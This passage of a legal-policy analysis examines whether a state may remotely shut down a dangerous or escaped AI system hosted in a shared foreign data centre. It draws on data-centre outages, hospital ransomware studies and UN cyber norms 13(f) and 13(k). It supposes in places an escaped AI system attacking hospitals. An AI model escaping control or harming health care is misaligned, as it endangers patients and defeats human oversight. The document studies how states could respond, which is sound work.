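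The argument would fail if the building did anything else, and AI sites often do. *Three Data Centers in One Week* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Yandex kept two of its three AI supercomputers at a data centre in Sasovo, south-east of Moscow, which also held tens of thousands of servers. The Free Press Journal reports that when that building stopped working in October 2026, services used by Russian Railways and the mobile operator MegaFon failed too. A company may also use the same machines to train a model one month and to run it for paying customers the next, and those customers may include a hospital.

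Britain has the clearest designation of data centres as critical, but its government has been reluctant to write an AI off switch into the law that would regulate those centres. Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* describes an amendment from Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, that would have let the state intervene if an AI model malfunctioned or someone turned it into a weapon. The government resisted the amendment, saying that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off".

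### What happens when shared hosting fails

The designations are based on the assumption that many essential services would fail along with a data centre. Accidents and wartime strikes since 2022 give a good idea of which services fail and how long they stay down.

According to the UK government paper, a heatwave in July 2022 disabled two separate data centres serving one English health trust. The failure took down most clinical IT systems at three hospitals, disrupted related community services and cost the trust £1.4 million in unplanned technology spending. A remote shutdown could likewise disable both a system and its backup if both depended on one operator's management software.

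In July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty software update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The UK government says the incident affected 60% of general practices by disrupting the software that holds appointments, prescriptions and health records. In the United States, Jeffrey Tully and colleagues at the University of California San Diego scanned hospital networks from the internet and reported in *JAMA Network Open* in 2025 that 759 of the 2,232 hospitals they examined showed service disruptions. Their method could detect only systems visible from outside, and not every disrupted system was involved in patient care, so the count is a better measure of how widely the fault spread than of harm to patients.

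The CrowdStrike outage is a warning about any shutdown that works by pushing a command through widely used software. CrowdStrike withdrew its update in under 90 minutes, but many machines that had already crashed had to be repaired by hand. The warning applies to shared data centres although CrowdStrike had not lost a building and most of the crashed machines were not in such centres.

An outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, is a closer match for a shutdown that destroys nothing. On 20 October 2025 a fault in the automated system that maintained internet address records for one of its databases made services in its northern Virginia region unreachable. Because many other AWS services relied on that database, problems continued for about 15 hours and reached banks, messaging apps and government websites in other countries. No hardware was damaged. An acting state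 that planned to switch a system off "for an hour" would have to consider that the operator might not be able to restore everything else as quickly.

Physical destruction can make the loss permanent. In September 2025 a battery fire at a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon took about 700 government systems offline. It also destroyed an online drive holding 858 terabytes of civil servants' work files, which had no separate backup. Because this was a government facility, the fire is weak evidence about commercial tenants, but it shows that even a well-resourced state can keep the only copy of important data in a single building.

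AWS customers in the Gulf had a similar experience in March 2026, when Iranian drones struck two of the company's data centres in the United Arab Emirates and a third in Bahrain suffered damage. These were acts of war, governed by the law of armed conflict, and are relevant here only because they show who depended on the data centres. AWS divides each region into separate "availability zones" so that customers can keep running if one fails. *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) reports that the strikes impaired two of the three zones in the Emirates at once and that the usual backup arrangements failed. Three large banks, two payment platforms and the ride-hailing company Careem reported outages. Millennium Post's *Future of Warfare* reports that millions of people in Dubai and Abu Dhabi could not pay for a taxi, order food or check their bank balance the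 next morning.

Six months later, AWS said it could not restore data that customers had kept only at two of the affected facilities, the Indian newspaper Mint reports. Most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or copies of data they could still reach. For a hospital, permanently losing the only copy of its records could matter more than the length of the outage. A day without records is dangerous, but doctors can fall back on paper until the records are restored.

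In October 2026 Ukrainian drones hit three Yandex data centres in four days. Yandex closed the sites in Sasovo and Vladimir completely and lost several modules of the third, in Kaluga. Its cloud platform's availability fell to about 30% of normal, according to figures from the monitoring group NetBlocks in 24hod.sk's *Ukrajinské útoky ochromili digitálne služby v Rusku* (2026). The disruption affected 84 cloud services, and Russian courts postponed dozens of hearings. UA.News' *In Russia, a large-scale outage of internet services occurred* reports that a state veterinary system and the website of St Petersburg's airport also went down.

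Yandex Cloud had more than 64,000 business customers, and replacing the damaged equipment could take up to six months, according to Infobae's *Ucrania golpeó tres centros de datos de Yandex y desató apagones digitales* (2026), which cites a source quoted in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Yandex waived its cloud fees from 8 to 31 October, according to the Czech news report *Drony ochromily ruský Google Yandex, lidé přestali vidět peníze na účtech* from Centrum.cz. The company therefore presumably expected serious disruption to last for weeks.

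The same report describes a service that depended on servers in another country. Kazakhstan's government confirmed that the servers holding its residents' personal data had run without interruption, because they were in Kazakhstan. Customers of Yandex's taxi and delivery app in Almaty still noticed the outage, since parts of the service relied on machines in Russia.

The Yandex figures call for caution. Heute's *Drei Angriffe legen Russlands Tech-Riesen Yandex lahm* reports that it was at first unclear how many of the failures at banks, railways and shops came from the damaged buildings. The war was also disrupting Russian power and communications in other ways. Most of the reported losses involved payments, transport, courts and websites, not hospitals.

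The strikes are good evidence of how many services can depend on a few buildings, because a service that fails when its data centre burns will also fail when someone cuts the data centre's power. They are a poor guide to how long a remote shutdown would last, because a remote command does not usually cause a fire. The AWS outage of 2025 is a better guide to duration.

### Why the acting state may not know who is inside

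A government planning a shutdown would want a list of the other tenants but would probably not find one. Hosting companies normally keep their customers' names confidential, for commercial reasons and because a customer list would help criminals choose a target. Some now also hide where their data centres are. The Free Press Journal reports that Yandex removed the locations of its data centres in four Russian regions from its own mapping service after the October strikes.

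The host state may not have a list of tenants either. Under the British bill, data centre operators would have to give the regulator, Ofcom, their name, address, contact details and representatives. The UK government paper does not include tenants in this information, but later rules could add categories and Ofcom could demand more from an operator. An official who receives an urgent call from abroad would therefore have to telephone the data centre to find out who its tenants are.

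A data centre's operator knows which customers it bills, but it may not know whether a hospital depends on the site. A hospital often buys its records system from a software company, which rents computing power from a cloud provider, which may in turn rent space in the operator's building. The operator's contract names only the cloud provider, so neither the operator nor a spy who stole its customer list would learn of the hospital.

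Customers can also be unaware of where their workloads run. Abuwasel writes that many of the companies exposed to the Gulf strikes had no meaningful presence in the Middle East and did not know their cloud workloads ran through the region. If a company may learn where its own systems are only when they fail, a foreign intelligence service has little chance of working it out within hours.

Even an accurate list would soon be out of date, because a data centre that held nothing critical last month could be running a hospital's emergency backup today. Cloud software routinely moves work between machines to balance demand or allow repairs, and emergencies cause much larger moves. AWS customers rebuilt their systems in other regions after the strikes. According to Heute, Yandex arranged for competitors to host some of its customers' services temporarily.

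Even a data centre's operator, which knows its buildings and customers far better than any outsider, can underestimate how much will fail in an attack. According to 24hod.sk, a Yandex employee told The Moscow Times anonymously that the strikes had larger consequences than the company had expected, although it had prepared for outages.

The acting state can still reasonably guess that a large commercial data centre hosts something that some government considers critical, because a few operators serve many customers. In Britain, ten operators earn 80% of the industry's revenue and control two-thirds of its working capacity, and 62% of large businesses rely on data centre services, according to the UK government paper. If officials find no hospital on their list, that is weak evidence that there isn't one, and it is safer to assume there is.

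## Attacks on hospitals: what states said during COVID-19 and after

Norm 13(f) does not mention hospitals, so it covers them only if their own government counts them as critical infrastructure. During the COVID-19 pandemic, hackers attacked hospitals in several countries, and governments publicly called such attacks unacceptable. About a year later, all UN members agreed that the pandemic had shown the importance of protecting health care through the norms on critical infrastructure.

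Almost all of these statements were about criminals and hostile hackers. A government that took a hospital offline while shutting down a dangerous AI system would say it was neither. The wording of the statements therefore matters, as does the evidence of what happens to patients when a hospital loses its computers.

### The attack on Brno University Hospital

On 13 March 2020, one day after the Czech government declared a state of emergency over COVID-19, ransomware spread through the network of the university hospital in Brno, the second-largest hospital in the country. Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attackers can demand money for the key. According to Healthcare IT News' *Cyberattack on Czech hospital forces tech shutdown during coronavirus outbreak*, staff first reported the infection at 5 a.m., and the hospital decided to disconnect all its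 networks. Its director, Jaroslav Šterba, said systems had been failing one after another, so every computer had to be shut down. Three hours later, the hospital announced over its loudspeakers that all surgery was cancelled.

Ambulances took most emergency patients to St. Anne's, another hospital in the city, which postponed its own planned operations to cope, Brno Daily reported that day in *Serious Cyber-attack Targets Brno University Hospital* (2020). The university hospital was also the region's main centre for treating coronavirus patients and analysing tests. According to Botek's *Brno University Hospital ransomware attack (2020)*, an entry in an online guide to international cyber law, doctors could not open patients' data and wrote their notes by hand. Some data was lost for good, and the hospital needed several weeks to recover fully. Botek lists the attackers as unknown but thinks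 they most likely wanted money.

Part of the disruption came from the hospital's own emergency decision to switch everything off. It acted in good faith, and patients still lost care. But the hospital had the right to turn off its own network, could warn its staff over the loudspeakers, and knew which patients were in the building. A foreign government breaking into a data centre would have none of these advantages.

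### What governments said between April and June 2020

A month after the Brno attack, the Czech cyber security agency, NÚKIB, warned of an extensive campaign against Czech computer systems, particularly those of health-care facilities. Its *Warning* (2020), dated 16 April, rated the threat "probable to highly probable" and recommended blocking remote access and making offline backups at once. NÚKIB issued it under the Czech cyber security act, which obliged the organisations it covered to take the threat into account. The agency was addressing potential victims, so it cited no UN norm and did not discuss what other states may do.

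The next day, US Secretary of State Mike Pompeo called on "the actor in question" to leave Czech health care and similar infrastructure alone, and on all states not to ignore criminals operating from their territory. Security Affairs' *US Government concerned by cyber attacks on Czech hospitals during COVID19 crisis* quotes his reference to the UN's "nonbinding norms", under which states refrain from intentionally damaging critical infrastructure and from knowingly letting others use their territory for malicious cyber activity. The quoted passages don't mention binding law.

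Pompeo had just condemned activity that "impairs the ability of hospitals" to deliver care, but his paraphrase of Norm 13(f) leaves out its second half, on impairing services to the public. Read narrowly, his version would not cover an attack that only made a hospital's systems unavailable. The omission is probably loose drafting and not a considered American position.

He also did not name the actor. According to Global News, an anonymous Czech official said it was unclear who was responsible. H-ISAC's *Hacking Healthcare* (2020), a newsletter from a group that health organisations use to share information on cyber threats, said the "forceful" press release raised more questions than it answered.

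Canada and the European Union issued statements on 30 April. Global Affairs Canada's *Statement on malicious cyber threats to the health sector* (2020) condemned "irresponsible and destabilizing actions that put people's lives at risk" and invoked the framework of responsible state behaviour, which is the UN's name for the norms, international law and related measures taken together.

The EU's declaration had more signatories and more legal content. Its text appears in a notice from Norway's foreign ministry, *EU-erklæring om skadelig cybervirksomhet som utnytter koronaviruspandemien* (Utenriksdepartementet, 2020). Norway joined the declaration on 12 May, and eleven other countries outside the EU did too, including Turkey, Serbia and Ukraine. The EU told "all perpetrators" to stop immediately. It also called on every country to exercise due diligence by taking appropriate action against attackers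 who operate from its territory, consistent with international law and the UN experts' reports of 2010, 2013 and 2015. The declaration is therefore closer to Norm 13(c), the territory norm, than to Norm 13(f).

One sentence in the EU text is broader and does not use the word "malicious": "Any attempt to hamper the ability of critical infrastructures is unacceptable." But an "attempt to hamper" suggests someone who wants the infrastructure to fail, and the paragraph later mentions perpetrators.

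In *UK condemns cyber actors seeking to benefit from global coronavirus pandemic*, published on 5 May, the UK government addressed both state and non-state attackers and said that international law and the norms of responsible state behaviour must be respected. Foreign Secretary Dominic Raab promised to counter those who carry out "reckless cyber attacks for their own malicious ends". A reckless attacker need not intend to harm patients, so "reckless" could describe a careless AI shutdown, but "malicious ends" could not if the government carrying it out was really trying to stop a dangerous system.

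Australia came closest to explicitly applying Norm 13(f) to hospitals. In a joint statement of 20 May, DFAT's *Unacceptable malicious cyber activity*, the foreign ministry and the national cyber security centre expressed concern about reports of attempts to "damage or impair" hospitals, medical services and crisis response organisations outside Australia. Unlike Pompeo, they used both of the norm's verbs, and they cited the UN norms as well as the agreement that international law applies in cyberspace. According to Gulf Times' *Australia concerned over malicious cyber attack on hospitals*, Tobias Feakin, Australia's ambassador for cyber affairs, called on "all countries" to cease such activity immediately and to stop supporting it, but did not name any.

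Two days later Estonia, then an elected member of the Security Council, convened an Arria-formula meeting on cyber stability. These are informal meetings at which Council members can hear from others but take no decisions. Australia again called attempts to damage or impair health infrastructure unacceptable (DFAT, *UNSC Arria-formula meeting*, 2020). It also rejected the idea that cyberspace needs new rules, saying that every UN member had already accepted that international law applies there and endorsed the eleven norms. The meeting brought the issue of hospitals to the Council informally, but it produced no text that binds the Council or its members.

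NATO's *Statement by the North Atlantic Council concerning malicious cyber activities* (2020) was the last of the group, issued on 3 June. The allies condemned malicious cyber activities against people whose work was critical to the pandemic response, including those in hospitals and research institutes. They separated law from norms more clearly than any of the other statements did, writing that international law "must be respected" and that all states have a role in upholding "voluntary norms".

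None of these governments said whether a state may disrupt a hospital in self-defence, to stop a greater danger, or by accident. They were condemning people who attacked hospitals in a pandemic, and had little reason to consider the question. Their silence should not be read as a deliberate refusal of every excuse or as permission.

### The Oxford Statement and the humanitarian call

International lawyers and humanitarian organisations went further than governments in the same weeks. On 21 May 2020, more than a hundred international lawyers published the first Oxford Statement, which came out of discussions at the University of Oxford on how international law protects health care from cyber operations. They signed as individuals, so the statement is evidence of expert opinion about the law and does not commit any government.

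Their second point matters most for a shutdown. They wrote that international law prohibits state cyber operations that have "serious adverse consequences for essential medical services in other States". This wording covers any operation with those effects, even if the state did not act maliciously, target a hospital or intend to harm patients. If the lawyers are right, an AI shutdown that seriously disrupts treatment abroad is unlawful on its face, and would therefore meet the condition in Norm 13(f) that the activity be contrary to international law.

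Their statement is a limited authority for that conclusion. It is short, and the signatories did not explain which rule of law supports the second point in which circumstances. Governments still disagree about some of the possible rules, such as sovereignty. The lawyers also wrote that other applicable rules of international law continue to apply. These could include the rules on necessity, which in narrow circumstances may excuse a state that breaches an obligation in order to avert a grave danger. An operation prohibited because of its effects could therefore still be excused because of the state's reasons for it.

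The Oxford signatories also wrote that once a state knows or should know of an operation from its territory that may harm health-care facilities abroad, it must take all feasible measures to stop the operation. If an escaped AI system were attacking hospitals, the acting state could cite this point when asking the host state to switch the system off. The point would be much less useful if the system had not yet harmed anyone's health care.

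On 26 May, the CyberPeace Institute, an organisation in Geneva that helps victims of cyberattacks, published a call for all governments to stop cyberattacks on hospitals, medical research and health workers. More than forty public figures signed it, including Peter Maurer, then president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the main guardian of the laws of war. They asked governments to work together at the UN to reaffirm the rules that prohibit such attacks. The call covered both peace and war, but it used the word "attacks" and did not discuss side effects. Campaigners have since asked for health care to be wholly off limits, which would be a broader rule than any in a UN text.

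### How health care entered the UN texts

The OEWG was already negotiating when ransomware hit Brno. Its Chair had circulated a first draft of the group's report in March 2020, so governments could consider the pandemic in their comments. One set of comments in the UN record of the talks proposed that the section on threats mention disruption of "healthcare/medical services, facilities and systems" during COVID-19. Australia, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Japan, Kazakhstan and the United States also jointly proposed naming medical services and facilities in the guidance on the critical infrastructure norms.

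They interpreted the existing norm without changing its wording. Communications Today, a trade publication, quotes Johanna Weaver explaining that Australia considered that the norm against intentionally damaging critical infrastructure already "encompasses medical services and facilities". She added that in a pandemic it was hard to think of anything more critical. Interpreting the norm this way avoided reopening a text that states had accepted in 2015. It also meant that hospitals would get the same protection as other critical infrastructure, under the same conditions.

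The approach largely succeeded. In the OEWG's March 2021 report, states listed medical facilities first among their examples of infrastructure a government may designate as critical. They also concluded that the pandemic had "accentuated the importance of protecting healthcare infrastructure", including medical services and facilities, through the norms on critical infrastructure. This consensus is stronger evidence of UN members' shared view than the press statements of 2020.

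Two months later, the GGE experts included health care in two parts of their own 2021 report. Paragraph 10, in the chapter on threats, lists "health sector entities" as a specific concern, separately from critical information infrastructure and infrastructure that provides essential services to the public. The experts did not define "entities", but it could include laboratories, medical researchers and companies that supply hospitals.

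In paragraph 45, part of the explanation of Norm 13(f), the experts wrote that the pandemic had heightened awareness of the importance of protecting "health care and medical infrastructure and facilities", including through "this norm and norms (g) and (h)". They then listed sectors such as energy and water as "other examples" of critical infrastructure, which implies that health care is an example too. A government could in theory still leave hospitals off its own list of critical infrastructure, but a foreign state that disrupted them would have little credibility if it relied on that omission.

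Over the next few years, concern about attacks on hospitals shifted towards ransomware gangs. On 8 November 2024 the Security Council held a formal meeting on ransomware attacks against hospitals. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the head of the World Health Organization, told members that such attacks can be "issues of life and death". Eduardo Conrado, president of the American hospital group Ascension, described an attack in May that cut off nurses at its 120 hospitals from electronic patient records. The company took 37 days to restore its systems.

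The American representative, Anne Neuberger, accused Russia of letting ransomware groups operate from its territory with impunity. Russia questioned whether the Council was the right place for the discussion. More than fifty countries issued a joint statement condemning the attacks, but the Council adopted nothing. The dispute was about what a state must do to stop criminals on its own soil, which the territory and assistance norms cover. It added little on what a government may do to a hospital abroad through its own operations.

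States came close to naming health care again in 2025. Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025), a record of the OEWG's meeting on 7 July, reports that many delegations supported references to attacks on health-care facilities, and that Ireland raised attacks on the health-care and maritime sectors. Four days later, states adopted the United Nations' 2025 final report, which mentions neither sector. In paragraph 17, they express concern about incidents that target "specific sectors" without naming them. Paragraph 34, in the norms section, refers only to critical infrastructure and critical information infrastructure in general.

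Paragraph 34 does not mention health care because states took its description of harm from paragraph 42 of the 2021 experts' report, which the footnote cites. They did not carry over paragraph 45, where health care appears.

The deletion probably had more to do with shortening the text than with hospitals. According to the Stimson Center, an American think tank, the report went through three revisions and was far shorter at the end than in its first draft. Digital Watch reports that several delegations thought the second revision gave too much space to threats to critical infrastructure. Removing every named sector would have addressed that complaint without anyone arguing that hospitals deserve less protection.

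The omission did not withdraw the earlier agreement, because states reaffirmed both 2021 reports without excluding the passages on health care. They also expressed concern in paragraph 24 that ransomware "disrupts essential services to the public", which describes what happened in Brno. A hospital's lawyer would still have to cite the 2021 texts, because the most recent consensus report does not mention hospitals.

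Czech diplomats kept working on the subject outside these negotiations. In a later statement welcoming a compendium on protecting health care, the Czech Ministry of Foreign Affairs described cyberattacks on the sector as "essentially attacks against people and their rights". Describing the harm this way makes it harder to dismiss an outage on the grounds that it damaged no equipment.

### What attacks have done to patients

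The governments that condemned attacks on hospitals in 2020 said the attacks endangered lives, but they had little systematic evidence for this at the time. Researchers have since measured the effects in several ways, and the results support the claim, although the number of deaths remains uncertain.

The best evidence on deaths comes from the United States. Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay, in *Hacked to Pieces?* (2023), linked a database of ransomware attacks on hospitals between 2016 and 2021 to claims from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. They compared attacked hospitals with others before and after each attack. The number of patients treated fell by 17% to 25% in the first week of an attack.

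To study deaths, the researchers looked at patients who were already in hospital when the attack began. They did this because an attacked hospital sends many new patients elsewhere, so the people it still admits may be sicker or healthier than usual. Among the patients already there, the share who died in hospital rose from roughly 3 in 100 to 4 in 100. The researchers estimated that ransomware killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients over the six years.

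That estimate leaves out younger patients, people whose ambulances were diverted, and anyone who died later at home, so the true number could well be higher. It is also a statistical estimate from a working paper, depends on a small number of additional deaths, and does not show which patients would otherwise have lived.

Attacks also affect hospitals that nobody has hacked. In May 2021 ransomware disrupted Scripps Health, a group of hospitals in San Diego, for about four weeks. Christian Dameff and colleagues, writing in *JAMA Network Open* in 2023, studied two nearby emergency departments that belonged to a different organisation. They compared the four weeks before the attack with the four weeks after it began:

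| Measure at the two neighbouring departments | Before | During the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Median time in the waiting room | 21 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Patients who left without being seen | 158 | 360 |
| Confirmed strokes | 22 | 47 |

Ambulance arrivals also rose by 35%. The increases came from patients who would have gone to Scripps, not from more strokes in San Diego, and the other hospitals had to treat them with the same staff. The study had no comparison group from another city and did not measure whether patients died or recovered less well.

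The same researchers later found that cardiac arrests at the neighbouring hospitals rose from 21 to 38 during the attack. Among patients whose hearts had stopped outside hospital, the share who survived with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5%, then recovered. A handful of patients accounts for this drop, so it may not be typical, and patients who arrived during the attack may have differed in other ways.

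Not every study has found additional deaths. The WannaCry worm of May 2017 spread by itself between vulnerable Windows computers around the world and disabled machines in many English hospitals. Saira Ghafur and colleagues (2019) compared hospital statistics for the week of the attack with a baseline and found that infected hospitals admitted about 6% fewer patients a day, but found no difference in mortality. They counted only deaths in emergency departments, and a small change is hard to detect in one week.

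WannaCry also illustrates a risk of using software to shut down an AI system. Britain and the United States blamed North Korea for the worm, which spread to whatever machines it could reach, and nothing suggests that its makers had chosen English hospitals as targets. A state that designed software to find copies of an AI system would face a similar danger if the software spread automatically, because it might reach hospitals its designers did not know about.

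On 14 May 2021 criminals encrypted systems belonging to Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs the country's public health service, and the HSE shut down its whole network to contain the attack. Hospitals cancelled large numbers of appointments and returned to paper. The attackers released a free decryption key six days later, but the HSE needed until September to restore almost all of its servers and applications, according to a review it commissioned from the consultancy PwC. The review covered security and recovery but did not measure what happened to patients, so it can't show how many people the attack harmed.

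In June 2024 criminals attacked Synnovis, a company that analyses blood tests for hospitals in south-east London. Doctors got test results and matched blood for transfusions more slowly, even though the criminals had not broken into the hospitals' own systems. King's College Hospital and Guy's and St Thomas', the two most affected hospital trusts, postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures. Staff later linked the attack to about 170 cases of patient harm, most of them minor.

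One patient died. In June 2025 King's College Hospital said its investigation had found that several factors contributed to the death, including a long wait for a blood test result because of the attack. The hospital did not say that the patient would otherwise have survived. The case count is also imperfect, because staff have to notice a problem and connect it to the attack before they report it.

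Synnovis resembles shared hosting more closely than Brno does. Several hospitals depended on this supplier, and disabling it delayed patient care without anyone interfering with the hospitals' own computers. A state that checked only whether a hospital rented space in a data centre could miss a laboratory like Synnovis.

Attackers have also hit a hospital by mistake. In September 2020 ransomware disabled the University Hospital in Düsseldorf, although the ransom note was addressed to the university. When police told them they had endangered patients, the attackers handed over the decryption key and disappeared. The hospital still turned away emergency patients for about two weeks. An ambulance took one woman to a hospital in Wuppertal instead, about 30 kilometres away, and she died. Prosecutors investigated whether the attackers were responsible for her death, but concluded that they could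 not prove the delay had caused it.

These studies and investigations show that losing computer systems delays treatment and strains neighbouring hospitals, and that recovery is slow even after the attackers hand over the decryption key. They all concern ransomware, and most of the outages lasted for days or weeks, so they can't be used to predict how many patients would be harmed if a hospital lost its records for twenty minutes.

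### Whether a good-faith shutdown is different

The acting state would argue that governments in 2020 were condemning a different kind of activity, which they called "malicious" in almost every statement. The EU spoke of perpetrators, NATO of activities directed against health services, and Britain of attackers pursuing their own ends. It would say that a government trying to stop a dangerous AI system seeks no money or advantage and would rather not affect the hospital. It could add that these were press statements about a particular crisis, and that nobody who drafted them was thinking about an AI system on a shared server.

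This is a good argument about the press statements, but the hospital's government has a better answer in the UN texts. States placed health care under the existing norms rather than creating a separate rule against malicious attacks on it. Norm 13(f) does not contain the word "malicious", although the 2015 experts used it in Norm 13(h), on requests for assistance. Claiming good motives therefore does not show that a state's operation falls outside Norm 13(f).

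Canada, the EU, Britain and NATO all objected that attacks on health care put lives at risk. That objection also applies to a shutdown, because a patient who waits too long for a blood result is in the same danger whoever switched off the laboratory. The Düsseldorf attackers did not mean to hit a hospital and tried to undo the damage, but few people would deny that the patients there were wronged.

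Still, harm to patients does not by itself prove that a state has violated the norm. The operation must also be unlawful, and governments can dispute whether "intentionally" applies to impairment as well as damage. Between 2020 and 2025, states established that the norm protects hospitals, but their statements about hospitals did not resolve that dispute or change the norm's other conditions.

The good-faith argument also depends on other governments believing it. Hospital staff would see servers fail and perhaps find signs of a break-in, but no ransom note. In the first hours, that would look like sabotage by a hostile state. The state that shut down the AI system might not want to reveal how it knew the system was dangerous. In 2020, governments condemned unnamed attackers within days, and they could easily do the same here.

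The acting state could reduce both the suspicion and the harm by immediately identifying itself and telling the operator exactly which machines it had disabled and how to restart them. That would distinguish it from a criminal gang, but the hospital might still not recover quickly. After an intrusion, a careful hospital checks its systems for anything left behind, and it would be unwise to take a foreign government's word that there is nothing to find. An intrusion meant to last an hour could therefore disrupt normal patient care for days.

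## The ban on harming emergency response teams

A hospital that finds signs of a break-in usually needs outside help to learn what happened and secure its systems. In many countries it can turn to a national emergency response team, known as a CERT or CSIRT. In norm 13(k), the UN experts asked states not to "conduct or knowingly support activity to harm the information systems" of another state's authorized teams, and not to use such teams "to engage in malicious international activity".

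A government planning an AI shutdown abroad has to consider both sentences of the norm. The shutdown could disable the systems of a foreign emergency response team that rents space in the same data centre as the AI. The government may also want its own team to carry out the shutdown, because the team's staff are used to finding and isolating dangerous software.

### What the teams do and why states protect them

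During an incident, a team takes reports from victims, sorts them by urgency and opens a case file, or ticket, for each. Its analysts study logs and samples of malicious code to work out how the intruder got in. They tell the victim what to disconnect and repair, warn other organisations with the same weakness, and contact the internet companies or foreign teams that can deal with the machines involved.

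ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, treats incident handling as an emergency response team's core service, according to Kerttunen and Tikk's *Putting Cyber Norms in Practice* (2021). Many teams also monitor networks, manage reports of software flaws and share technical knowledge. A team may serve a small group of companies, the residents of a city or a whole country.

The 2021 UN experts explained the norm in paragraphs 65 to 68 of their report. They called the teams essential for detecting ICT incidents and limiting the damage. They wrote that harming a team can undermine trust, hinder its work and have "wider, often unforeseen consequences across sectors". They noted that many states classify their teams as critical infrastructure, which the 2015 experts had suggested as an option. Norm 13(f) also protects the teams in those countries, so a shutdown that disabled one could violate both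 norms.

The 2021 experts stressed that states should avoid politicizing the teams and respect "the independent character of their functions". They didn't define politicization. The practical worry is that a team will share less technical data with a foreign counterpart if it expects the data to reach an intelligence service. GPPi's *National CSIRTs and Their Role in Computer Security Incident Response* (2015) had already described friction between response teams and security policy-makers as UN diplomats took more interest in the teams' work.

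An emergency response team can have independent functions without being an independent organisation. Kerttunen and Tikk report that the national teams of Laos, Myanmar and Vietnam operate under ministries, and that Azerbaijan's belongs to a state service for special communication and information security. In paragraph 68, the UN experts suggested policies or rules that set out a team's status, authority and mandate and distinguish its functions from those of the rest of government.

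### Whether the first sentence is stricter than Norm 13(f)

The two norms have similar openings but differ in ways that matter to a shutdown:

| | Norm 13(f) | Norm 13(k), first sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Activity covered | "ICT activity" | "activity" |
| Legal condition | Contrary to the state's obligations under international law | None |
| State of mind | "intentionally damages", and perhaps intentional impairment | No adverb, though "to harm" may imply a purpose |
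| What it protects | Critical infrastructure and its services to the public | The information systems of another state's authorized response teams |

An earlier American text suggests that the legal condition in Norm 13(f) was added deliberately. Painter (2015), in *Testimony of Christopher M. E. Painter*, gave a Senate subcommittee the US wording of both norms six weeks before the experts finished their report. Painter, the State Department's coordinator for cyber issues, said the United States had proposed several of its norms to the group. His version of the critical infrastructure norm did not mention international law. The experts included that condition in Norm 13(f) but not in Norm 13(k). However, the wording the United States proposed in private may have differed from Painter's testimony.

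Read literally, then, Norm 13(k) covers even lawful harm to a response team. But the experts state in the introduction to the norms that norms are not meant to rule out otherwise lawful action. If that statement adds a legal condition to every norm, the phrase missing from Norm 13(k) makes no difference, and the norm is no stricter than Norm 13(f) on this point.

But that reading would make the condition in Norm 13(f) unnecessary. The general statement more plausibly means that a voluntary norm can't make lawful conduct unlawful. Other governments could still say that a state had fallen short of a standard it accepted. Norm 13(k) would then be stricter politically, without adding a legal prohibition.

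This could matter because governments disagree about which cyber operations are unlawful. Britain, for example, does not accept that sovereignty by itself creates a specific rule against cyber operations. A government with that view might argue that taking a foreign team's email offline for a day broke no law. If it were right, Norm 13(f) would not apply, but other governments could still object under Norm 13(k).

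The missing "intentionally" is weaker evidence that the norm is strict, because "activity to harm" is ambiguous. It can mean activity whose purpose is to harm, which would not cover a shutdown aimed only at an AI company, or activity that does harm. Commentators have paraphrased the norm both ways. Digital Watch's *UN Cyber Norm K* refers to "activities that harm" the teams' systems, which would include side effects. ICT4Peace's *Global Cyber Security and permanent Mechanism* (2026) calls the norm a ban on "attacks", which more naturally suggests a target.

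Painter's version covered only activity "intended to prevent national CSIRTs from responding to cyber incidents". The experts dropped the word "intended", perhaps to widen the norm or because they thought "to harm" already expressed intent. The ordinary meaning of "to harm" slightly favours requiring intent. The 2021 explanation favours the wider reading, which doesn't require it, because a team that can't work leaves victims without help whether or not anyone meant to disable it. A government that knew its operation would disable a team would be unwise to rely on the narrower reading.

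The sentence also omits the word "ICT", so it could cover cutting a data centre's power by hand. Weaver read the norm more narrowly in her 2020 submission, writing that it, like the others, concerns ICT activity "with the potential to threaten international peace and stability". A few hours without email at one team might not meet that test. Weaver was a member of the 2021 group, but the group did not include the test in its explanation of Norm 13(k), so her submission is better evidence of her own view than of what states agreed.

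### When a response team shares the data centre

Suppose a national emergency response team keeps its email, case files and network monitoring on the same cloud service as the escaped AI system. The acting state switches off a group of servers, and several hospitals lose their records. They try to report the outage, but the team can't receive their messages or open its case files. Its monitoring has also stopped, so its analysts can't see whether the failure is spreading.

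The outage would also make it harder for the acting state to explain itself. If the state emails the national team to say what it has done, but the team's email runs on the disabled servers, the message will not arrive and the team will spend longer treating the shutdown as an unexplained attack.

The acting state might argue that the servers belonged to the cloud company and so were not "the information systems of" the team. This argument is poor because the 2021 experts were concerned with the team's ability to do its work, which depends as much on rented computers as on its own. The state could also argue that switching a server off does not harm it. But a team that cannot use its ticketing system during an emergency has lost the system's function, even if every file survives.

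The norm covers only "authorized" teams, which suggests that a state must have given the team its role, for example by establishing it as a national team or formally designating an organisation to act as one. An authorized team for a single sector, such as health, could qualify. A hospital's own security staff or the cloud operator's engineers probably would not, although they may do more of the repair work. The team must also belong to "another State", which includes a third country whose team rents space in the data centre.

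It is not established how many national teams depend on commercial cloud services. The UN experts did not discuss where teams keep their systems, and practice varies. Many teams use RTIR to track cases and MISP to share technical details of attacks. Both programs are open-source, so a team can run them on its own machines. Companies provide other services. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which coordinates the national response to serious incidents, relies on Cloudflare and Accenture to run a service that stops public bodies' computers from connecting to known malicious websites. Losing that service would weaken protection across the public sector, but the centre could still answer phone calls.

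The acting state can find some of these connections before it acts. Public internet records usually show which company receives a team's email, and checking them takes minutes. Many teams also publish their contact details and say whom they serve. Ticketing and monitoring systems are harder to trace from outside. Still, a government would find it harder to claim ignorance about a response team than about a hospital whose software supplier rents space through two other companies.

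### Using a response team to carry out the shutdown

The second sentence of Norm 13(k) restricts how a government may use its own emergency response team. A state that orders its national team to break into a foreign data centre is plainly using an authorized team for international activity. The dispute would be about whether that activity is "malicious", a word that neither the 2015 experts nor the 2021 explanation of the norm defines.

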